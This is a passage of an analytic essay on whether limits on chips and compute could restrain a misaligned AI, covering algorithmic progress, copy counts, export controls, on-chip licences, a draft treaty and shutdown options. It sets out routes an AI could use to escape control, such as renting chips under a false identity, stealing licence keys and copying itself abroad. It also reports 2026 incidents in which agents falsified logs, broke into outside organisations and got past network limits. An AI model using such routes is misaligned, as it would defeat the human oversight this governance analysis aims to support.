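Much of the gap disappeared when they varied the scale. They trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and their predecessors, LSTMs, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 compute budgets gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale, and the innovations that work equally well at any scale contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

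Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers would lose the gains that appear only in larger training runs. They would also have trouble identifying the methods that produce those gains, because a method that will eventually transform the field may look ordinary in a small test.

The evidence for this is good but covers a narrow range. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models and most of the recent work on reinforcement learning. Under a freeze on new chips, developers would keep today's compute and everything Transformers already gain from it, and would lose only the further gains from larger runs.

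Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple model of the worst case for an AI that can't get more chips. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute, and suppose capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. Better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*, after which capability stays at *T*² however good they become. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and had little reason to look for others. An AI that expected to stay on the same chips would look for methods that made better use of them, as university groups with small budgets already do. Nobody has yet tried this with the resources of a leading AI company, so how much such a search would find is unknown.

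### The software feedback loop

The software feedback loop could make these gains come much faster, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. But the easy improvements usually come first, which could slow the loop.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the loop with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

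d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *F* is research effort, which combines researchers' work with the compute they use for experiments. The constant *θ* sets the overall pace. If *φ* is below 1, each percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

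Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their work can fully replace experimental compute. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so *F* eventually grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives growth proportional to *A*^(*φ* + *λ*), which accelerates if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. If the sum is 1.1, each doubling of *A* takes about 7% less time than the one before. If it is 0.9, each takes about 7% longer, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

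Economists usually write the same condition as *λ*/(1 − *φ*) > 1. The ratio is the return to research effort, which is the number of times the quality of the algorithms doubles in the long run for each doubling of effort.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that past returns to software research had been high enough to make acceleration plausible once AI could do the work without people. In a companion paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central estimate of about 1.2 for the return, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

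The central estimate of 1.2 is only just above the threshold, and the range includes values at which the loop dies out. The estimate also comes from a period when human researchers had more compute for experiments every year, and an AI confined to existing chips would lack that growth.

### Could experiments hold it back?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million new AI researchers might all be waiting for the same experiments. Running the AI researchers would also use up chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a developer short of compute for experiments should run no AI researchers at all unless their ideas are better than those of its best people.

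Davidson and others reply that good researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models and extrapolate the results. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, at least if experiments don't have to get larger.

Economists describe this disagreement with a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. It measures how easily one input can replace another, in this case research labour and experimental compute. With *K* for compute, *L* for labour and *γ* for the weight on compute, research effort is

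*F* = [*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*). The table sets *γ* at one half, holds compute constant and shows how much research effort grows as labour increases:

| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 2.9× | 7.5× | 17× | 512× |
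| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | no limit |

When *σ* is below 1, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that the loop then cannot produce explosive growth unless *φ* is above 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI. They consider that fairly implausible. But the ceiling can still be high, depending on *σ*. With *σ* at 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles research effort, while at 0.9 the ceiling is 512 times the starting level. A loop that stalled after a gain that large could already have changed what an AI was able to do.

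Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per researcher, that suggests they could easily substitute one for the other. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1, so on this measure a shortage of compute would not stop the loop.

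Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a company's best models, or at least a fixed fraction of their size. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as the cost of each operation fell. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. Under this assumption, they were paying more for something that researchers couldn't replace, and the estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

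So the same purchases support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the best models. The data are too weak to settle the matter. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, and they acknowledge that an error in this assumption could badly distort the second estimate. The assumption is hard to reconcile with a later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

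The first estimate also depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, though the margin of error includes values above 1. The evidence does not rule out a strong loop on existing chips, but it gives little reason to assume one.

### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues approached the question through what AI contributes to research today. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate by itself with no growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

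1. the return to research effort, which they set at 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
2. the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks
3. the response of capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 on their scale

The product exceeds 1 if each point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

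They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Engineers in an Anthropic survey reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so on their numbers the loop cannot yet sustain itself. But they expect the contribution per point to rise as AI improves, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

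The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, and everything else in the calculation stays the same, the return to research effort is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. A more cautious estimate of AI's contribution falls below both thresholds. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported that AI had raised their productivity by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point.

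An experiment by METR tested more directly how AI agents use extra inference compute. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers compete. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on people continued to produce gains. This is evidence against a strong loop, because running more copies on the same chips stopped helping. But the experiment covers only one task and current agents. Anthropic's own tests suggest rapid improvement. Its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

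Running more copies of an AI may also have a very different effect from making each copy more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately on a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency gains increase the amount of AI research work per chip, while capability gains reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. The model treats the tasks as complements, so plentiful AI labour on some cannot make up for scarce human labour on the rest. That may explain why the loop looks weak while people still do part of the work, and it suggests the loop could strengthen quickly as they do less. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for training or experiments, so it applies only where there is enough for both.

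Forecasters in a METR study from August 2025 thought the growth rate of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) was unlikely to triple by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. Both forecasts predate the Mythos Preview results.

### How many copies could existing chips run?

Even with no further progress in software, an AI could have a very large workforce. A rough estimate is

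copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker-equivalent

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A worker-equivalent is enough AI activity to match one person on a task the model can do. One example of a large AI data centre is New Carlisle, which has 700,000 H100-equivalents. It was the largest known in mid-2026, but Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest.

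The other two numbers are much less certain. IntuitionLabs' *Measuring AI serving performance* reports 98,443 tokens per second from eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That is about 5,000 tokens per second per H100-equivalent, if one B200 counts as a little over two H100s. Benchmark results like this overstate the speed of the hardware in practice, and a large model keeping track of long tasks could easily be ten or more times slower.

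*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* proposes tracking whether AI systems can do the work of one person using the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. Over eight hours, 100 tokens per second comes to 2.9 million tokens, and 1,000 tokens per second comes to 29 million. The most generous assumption is that a worker-equivalent needs only a single stream of text at 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes users will accept.

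| Assumptions | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per worker-equivalent | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 200 | 1,000 | 140,000 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 100 | 7 million |
| Optimistic | 5,000 | 35 | 100 million |

All three rows assume that every chip works and runs the same model, and that none is used for training or experiments. The copies would also work around the clock, or 168 hours a week, so 7 million of them would work as many hours as about 29 million people with 40-hour weeks.

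Other estimates fall within this range. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed calculates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour on tasks that models already solve, which would give New Carlisle 1.4 million workers. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines a powerful future AI running as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, on clusters of the size he expects by about 2027.

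Karnofsky made an early version of this calculation in 2022, in the essay on Cold Takes. He estimated that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He divided the compute used in training by the compute one copy needs for a year. If training took 10^30 operations and a copy needed 10^14 per second, the result would be about 300 million copies.

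No developer is known to have trained a model at close to that scale. The largest training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Using the same estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, that would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year. Reasoning models have weakened the estimate further, because they can use far more compute on a task than Karnofsky's ratio implies. His conclusion that there would be many copies has held up better than the number, because companies have built far more compute for inference than any one training run has used.

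A population of this size would be far larger than the human workforce it might replace in AI research. *Counting AGIs* estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of people are behind recent progress, and even the pessimistic row exceeds that. If the copies were as good as human researchers, labour would no longer be scarce, and the speed of further progress would depend mainly on experiments and on how much the copies duplicated one another's work. Copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so 7 million of them would contribute less than 7 million different people.

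### What a freeze on new chips would cap

If war, law or the loss of a few fabs stopped production of AI chips, and an AI could not restart it with robots, the total number of operations per second would be capped. That would also cap the number of copies of any given model that could run on given software.

A developer, or an AI with control of the site, could use New Carlisle's existing chips to train a much larger model than any known today. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If New Carlisle ran at 40% of its capacity for a year, it could complete a training run of about 9 × 10^27 operations, roughly 18 times as many as Grok 4's. Further growth without more chips would require longer runs or pooling several sites.

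An AI could also acquire existing chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. An AI that began with all of their compute and gained the rest would have at least four times as much as it started with. Epoch AI also reports that five large technology companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a few owners hold much of the rest.

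Software would keep improving, though perhaps more slowly. Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and training algorithms for these models have become about three times as efficient each year, so effective training compute has grown roughly fifteenfold a year. A freeze would end the growth in compute once developers had used the spare capacity in existing data centres. Algorithms might still become three times as efficient each year if researchers turned to methods suited to a fixed scale. If those gains depended on growing compute, the rate might fall towards the 1.5 times a year that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Gundlach's group for small-scale training.

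Existing chips would also wear out. If 9% failed each year and software became 1.5 times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow by more than a third annually. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, though this may reflect how long chips are worth running rather than how long they physically last. If a third of the stock failed each year, the same software gains would only offset the losses.

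## Can people restrain a misaligned AI through its chips?

Compute governance is an attempt to limit the supply of chips and to control who uses existing chips and what they do with them. War or an accident could also limit the supply without anyone planning it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the standard account of why chips are a good point of control. AI also needs data, algorithms and trained models, but these are information, so it is hard to stop people copying them. Chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to supply, and a few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain. Large-scale AI often needs thousands of chips in one place, drawing so much power that the site is hard to hide. Officials can also count the chips and measure the operations they perform.

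This account fits companies and governments better than a misaligned AI. A company that wants more chips has to buy or rent them, so others can refuse. A misaligned AI would probably start out on chips its developer already had and was willing to let it use.

### Who gets the chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. The Commerce Department decides which foreign buyers can get them, and its policy has changed repeatedly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. An H200 performs about as many operations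 per second as an H100, so if most of the approved chips were H200s, together they would have had roughly the computing power of the New Carlisle data centre.

Congress is moving towards tighter rules on chip exports. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 42–2 in January for a bill that sets two thresholds of chip performance. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower threshold and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach a version of this bill, the AI Overwatch Act, and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. None of the three measures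 had become law at that point.

The AI Overwatch Act also deals with rented chips. A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip may still be able to use one over the internet, in a data centre in a third country. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this in November 2026. A misaligned AI with money and a false identity could use the same loophole to rent chips without moving any hardware.

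The Match Act, another of the measures, restricts sales of the machines that make chips. An earlier version would have stopped firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese fabs already own. Eastland reports that the current version lets them do so with US permission. Of everything in these bills, the limit on servicing comes closest to the argument from dependence, because it would use the need for human maintenance as leverage, though over Chinese chipmakers rather than a misaligned AI.

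The last of the three, the Chip Security Act, is about finding out where chips have gone. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time *t*, the chip can be no further away than

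*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China. The test can prove that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a congested network also delays replies. And a chip that stops answering could be anywhere.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Shortly before the December agreement in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report where its processors are.

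Smugglers get many chips past the present rules. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China within three months. Smugglers typically use a shell company to import the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them on. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000, with the largest going straight into a data centre. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that two months later the Senate passed a separate bill to reward whistleblowers with 10 to 30% of the resulting fines.

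These losses are small beside the millions of chips sold legally each year, so export controls probably limit how much compute China has. They do very little to restrain a misaligned AI at an American company, which needs no export licence. They would help against such a system mainly if it copied itself abroad, because people could use good records of who had chips and where to decide which buildings to search.

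### What the chips may do

A government could also let developers keep their chips but restrict how they use them. The simplest rule requires developers to report large training runs or dangerous incidents. Federal proposals of this kind were still pending at the end of 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting one of them, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

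A regulator that does not trust the reports has to check what the chips are doing. With the algorithms of 2025, training a large model meant moving far more data between chips than running one did, so network traffic, power use and heat could help an inspector tell the two apart. A regulator could also make large-scale training impractical by allowing only slow connections between chips. Or it could ask the developer to declare each job, then rerun a sample to see whether the results match.

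Expiring licences would go further by making the chip itself depend on people. A secure part of the chip would hold a licence, signed with a secret key, that permitted a certain amount of computing. Once the chip used up that allowance, it would slow down or stop until somebody issued a new licence. In 2024, researchers at RAND described a version called offline licensing, which would work without an internet connection.

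Such a licence would stop an AI much faster than cutting off its supply of replacement chips. Without new chips, an AI could run for years on its existing hardware, but with 30-day licences it could run for at most 30 days after the last renewal. Robots that could repair a data centre would not help it unless they could also make unlicensed chips or defeat the lock. The AI would also stop if people could not agree on whether to renew its licences, whereas normally it would keep running until somebody decided to stop it.

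That advantage could easily disappear in practice. Every late renewal would cost the owner money, so companies would want to automate renewals, and an automatic renewal involves no human judgement. The secret key would also be a valuable target, because an AI that stole it, or persuaded the people who held it, could license itself.

No country is known to require expiring licences for AI chips. The Chip Security Act would only direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. In 2024 Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that developers would need two to five years to design on-chip controls that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state, though weaker versions might take only months. Even if every chip sold from 2026 onwards had such controls, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would not. If 9% of those failed each year, about 12 million would still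 be working five years later.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for combining these controls comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the plan article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a moratorium modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

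The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, on which each would have a veto. The central rules limit the number of operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors both consent |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
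| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The limits are strict. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations as the agreement would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, and because improving algorithms let developers achieve more with the same number of operations.

Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. That many chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The New Carlisle data center, running at 40% of its capacity, could perform 10^24 operations in about an hour. Inspectors would have to watch large sites continuously, because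 an annual visit would miss almost everything that runs there.

The large sites could mostly stay where they are and in private hands. Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeated runs of declared jobs. Each country would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and update its register of clusters at least every 90 days. The draft also allows for the executive council to disable chips remotely if it cannot verify that their owners are complying. If no method gave enough assurance about a site, its chips would have to stay off, and inspectors would check that they did.

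Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could cap annual production so that no country could build up capacity, leave the agreement and quickly train a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues think authorities could find most of the world's chips. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably locate those with about 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. The 16-chip rule would therefore be the hardest part for governments to enforce.

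The agreement would also ban some research, because algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, the monitoring limit would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one within three years to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the restricted research, and propose checking on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

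They acknowledge that such an agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggest reaching it in stages.

This plan is meant to stop people from creating a dangerous AI, and it would be much less useful against one that already existed. It lets people keep running models trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues say that checking whether an existing AI is doing dangerous work is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought this gap was acceptable, because it was not obvious that running the AI systems of the time could advance superintelligence much. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview made better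 research decisions than people in most of its tests, which makes that reasoning harder to rely on. A government that adopted the plan now would probably also need to control inference.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Actual diplomacy is far more modest. After a summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and China's foreign ministry described the plan similarly (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two sides were establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes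 him as saying he expects them to share good practice in testing models before release.

A warning channel between the US and China could help people recognise a problem sooner, though it wouldn't limit anyone's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's results may already be close to the most the two countries' current relationship allows.

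### Whether the chips run at all

The most direct way to stop an AI is to turn off its hardware. A data centre's operator can end a job in software, disconnect the site from the network or open the circuit breakers. A power company can cut the supply from outside, but this takes longer because backup generators would keep the AI running until someone went in and stopped them or their fuel ran out, which might take a day or more. If an AI had taken over the building's control systems, people would have to rely mainly on manual switches.

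Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few decisions could shut much of it down. But a shutdown would also stop everything else on the same machines, including services that hospitals, banks and governments had come to rely on. As AI becomes more useful, people will want more evidence of misalignment before they turn it off.

Developers can stop work on their own systems and sometimes do, as OpenAI did in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.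 In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It said in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

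The companies lost weeks of training and testing to the pauses, and OpenAI lost a planned release. Those are substantial losses for companies racing each other, and it is encouraging that they accepted them. But both companies controlled the hardware, decided for themselves when to stop, and could restart when they were satisfied. The pauses therefore provide little evidence about whether a government could stop an unwilling developer, or whether anyone could stop an AI that had moved to other people's computers.

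The companies' delay in noticing is more worrying. OpenAI connected the July attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim made it public. Copying a one-terabyte model at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. Developers can slow this down by limiting outgoing traffic, but an AI that escaped those limits could copy itself elsewhere in less than nine days.

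### If the AI has already spread

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what governments could do if an AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. It looks for measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly by itself, and considers three: nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and using other AI systems to fight the rogue one.

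A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids. Near the centre of the affected area, the field could reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. But the strongest effects cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be staggered, because the atmosphere takes time to recover between pulses.

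Even this might not destroy the AI's chips. Metal walls without windows would weaken the field about tenfold, and many data centres have similar protection. Power lines are more vulnerable, so the attack might harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that such an attack may not be viable.

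People could shut down the internet to try to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The largest network companies could withdraw the routes that tell other networks where to send data, but many of these companies are outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act together. An alternative is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the addresses had expired. People would find the internet almost unusable, but an AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses.

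Cutting the physical connections would be harder to evade but much harder to do. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private networks would still carry some. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose their connections too. Copies of the AI would still be running on whatever chips they had reached, and Vermeer points out that people would have to find and remove them without using the internet.

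The remaining option is to release software against the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. Another kind would search for copies of the AI and delete them. This software might have an advantage, because its owners could run it on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. But software capable enough to win might also be hard to control. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others, though it is highly speculative.

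Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably would not provide a reliable solution, so governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. His scenario is deliberately extreme because it assumes that the AI can already survive without human maintainers, which removes the dependence that might otherwise have limited it. He also leaves out cutting the power to data centres, because he considers only measures that could work worldwide. Where authorities could identify the AI's location, he expects more targeted measures such as this to be better. His results therefore show how bad the options become after people have lost track of an AI, but are much less informative about the chance of stopping one at a known site.

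### Recognising the problem and agreeing to act

All of these ways of stopping an AI depend on someone realising that it is misaligned. In 2026 the agents revealed their misalignment by attacking outsiders. A misaligned AI that understood it could be shut down would have good reason to behave well until a shutdown could no longer stop it.

Even an open attack might not reveal who was behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players advised the US president on a global cyberattack. The players did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, set about a week later. The designers chose that delay, so it does not show how long identification would take in practice. But the players found that they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government facing a real attack would probably suspect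 a rival country first.

People would also have to agree on what to do. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts had limited optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The survey came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds. Since then, according to Lau and colleagues, a group of American business leaders has called for the government to have the power to halt deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks. A clear legal power would shorten the debate in an emergency, but officials would still have to be convinced that there was an emergency.

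Finally, people would have to reach the chips that the AI was using. The earlier estimates of how many copies a chip can run suggest that 1,000 H100s could support about 10,000 worker-equivalents, with a range from 200 to 140,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a site of that size. Sixteen H100s, the most that their proposed agreement would leave unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at one byte each. Small clusters would be poorly suited to training a better AI, but they could keep an existing one running while people switched off the large data centres.

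### Buying time without recognition

Defenders of compute governance can reply that a general limit on chips does not require anyone to know which AI is misaligned, because it reduces the compute available to all of them. With less compute, a misaligned AI can run fewer copies of itself and improves more slowly, so people have longer to discover what is wrong with it.

How much time this buys depends on software. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a hundredfold if the stock of chips grew at different rates, and if software became either 3 or 1.5 times as efficient each year:

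| Annual growth in chips | Software 3× a year | Software 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.5× | 3.1 years | 5.7 years |
| None | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |

A complete freeze on the number of chips gains about two years if software progress is fast and nearly eight if it is slow. If the freeze also slowed software progress, it would gain more than two years even if progress was fast at first. The figures also depend on nobody cheating and the freeze applying everywhere.

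A freeze that applied only in some countries would achieve less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the freeze elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them would be far more drastic, and a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the ones it needed. Scher and colleagues decided against proposing this because they think monitoring can work while keeping the benefits of existing AI.

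The reply does address the problem of recognizing misalignment, since governments can limit chips out of general worry about AI or for reasons unrelated to misalignment, as US export controls already show. But somebody still has to agree to the limits, and controls aimed at a rival country leave the leading American developers free to keep growing.

The extra time would help only if people used it to make AI safer or get better at detecting misalignment. It could also weaken the AI's dependence on human labour. The MIRI draft limits chips and research on general AI, but it encourages research on robots for specific tasks. During a long pause in AI development, companies could therefore keep building machines to do the physical work in fabs, power stations and data centres.

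## Can today's robots do the work that people do for AI?

The physical work behind AI includes assembling servers, replacing failed parts, servicing the machines in fabs and clearing trees from power lines. Robots already do some of this work. Whether they could do the rest depends more on what they can do without human help than on how many robots there are.

### How many robots are working

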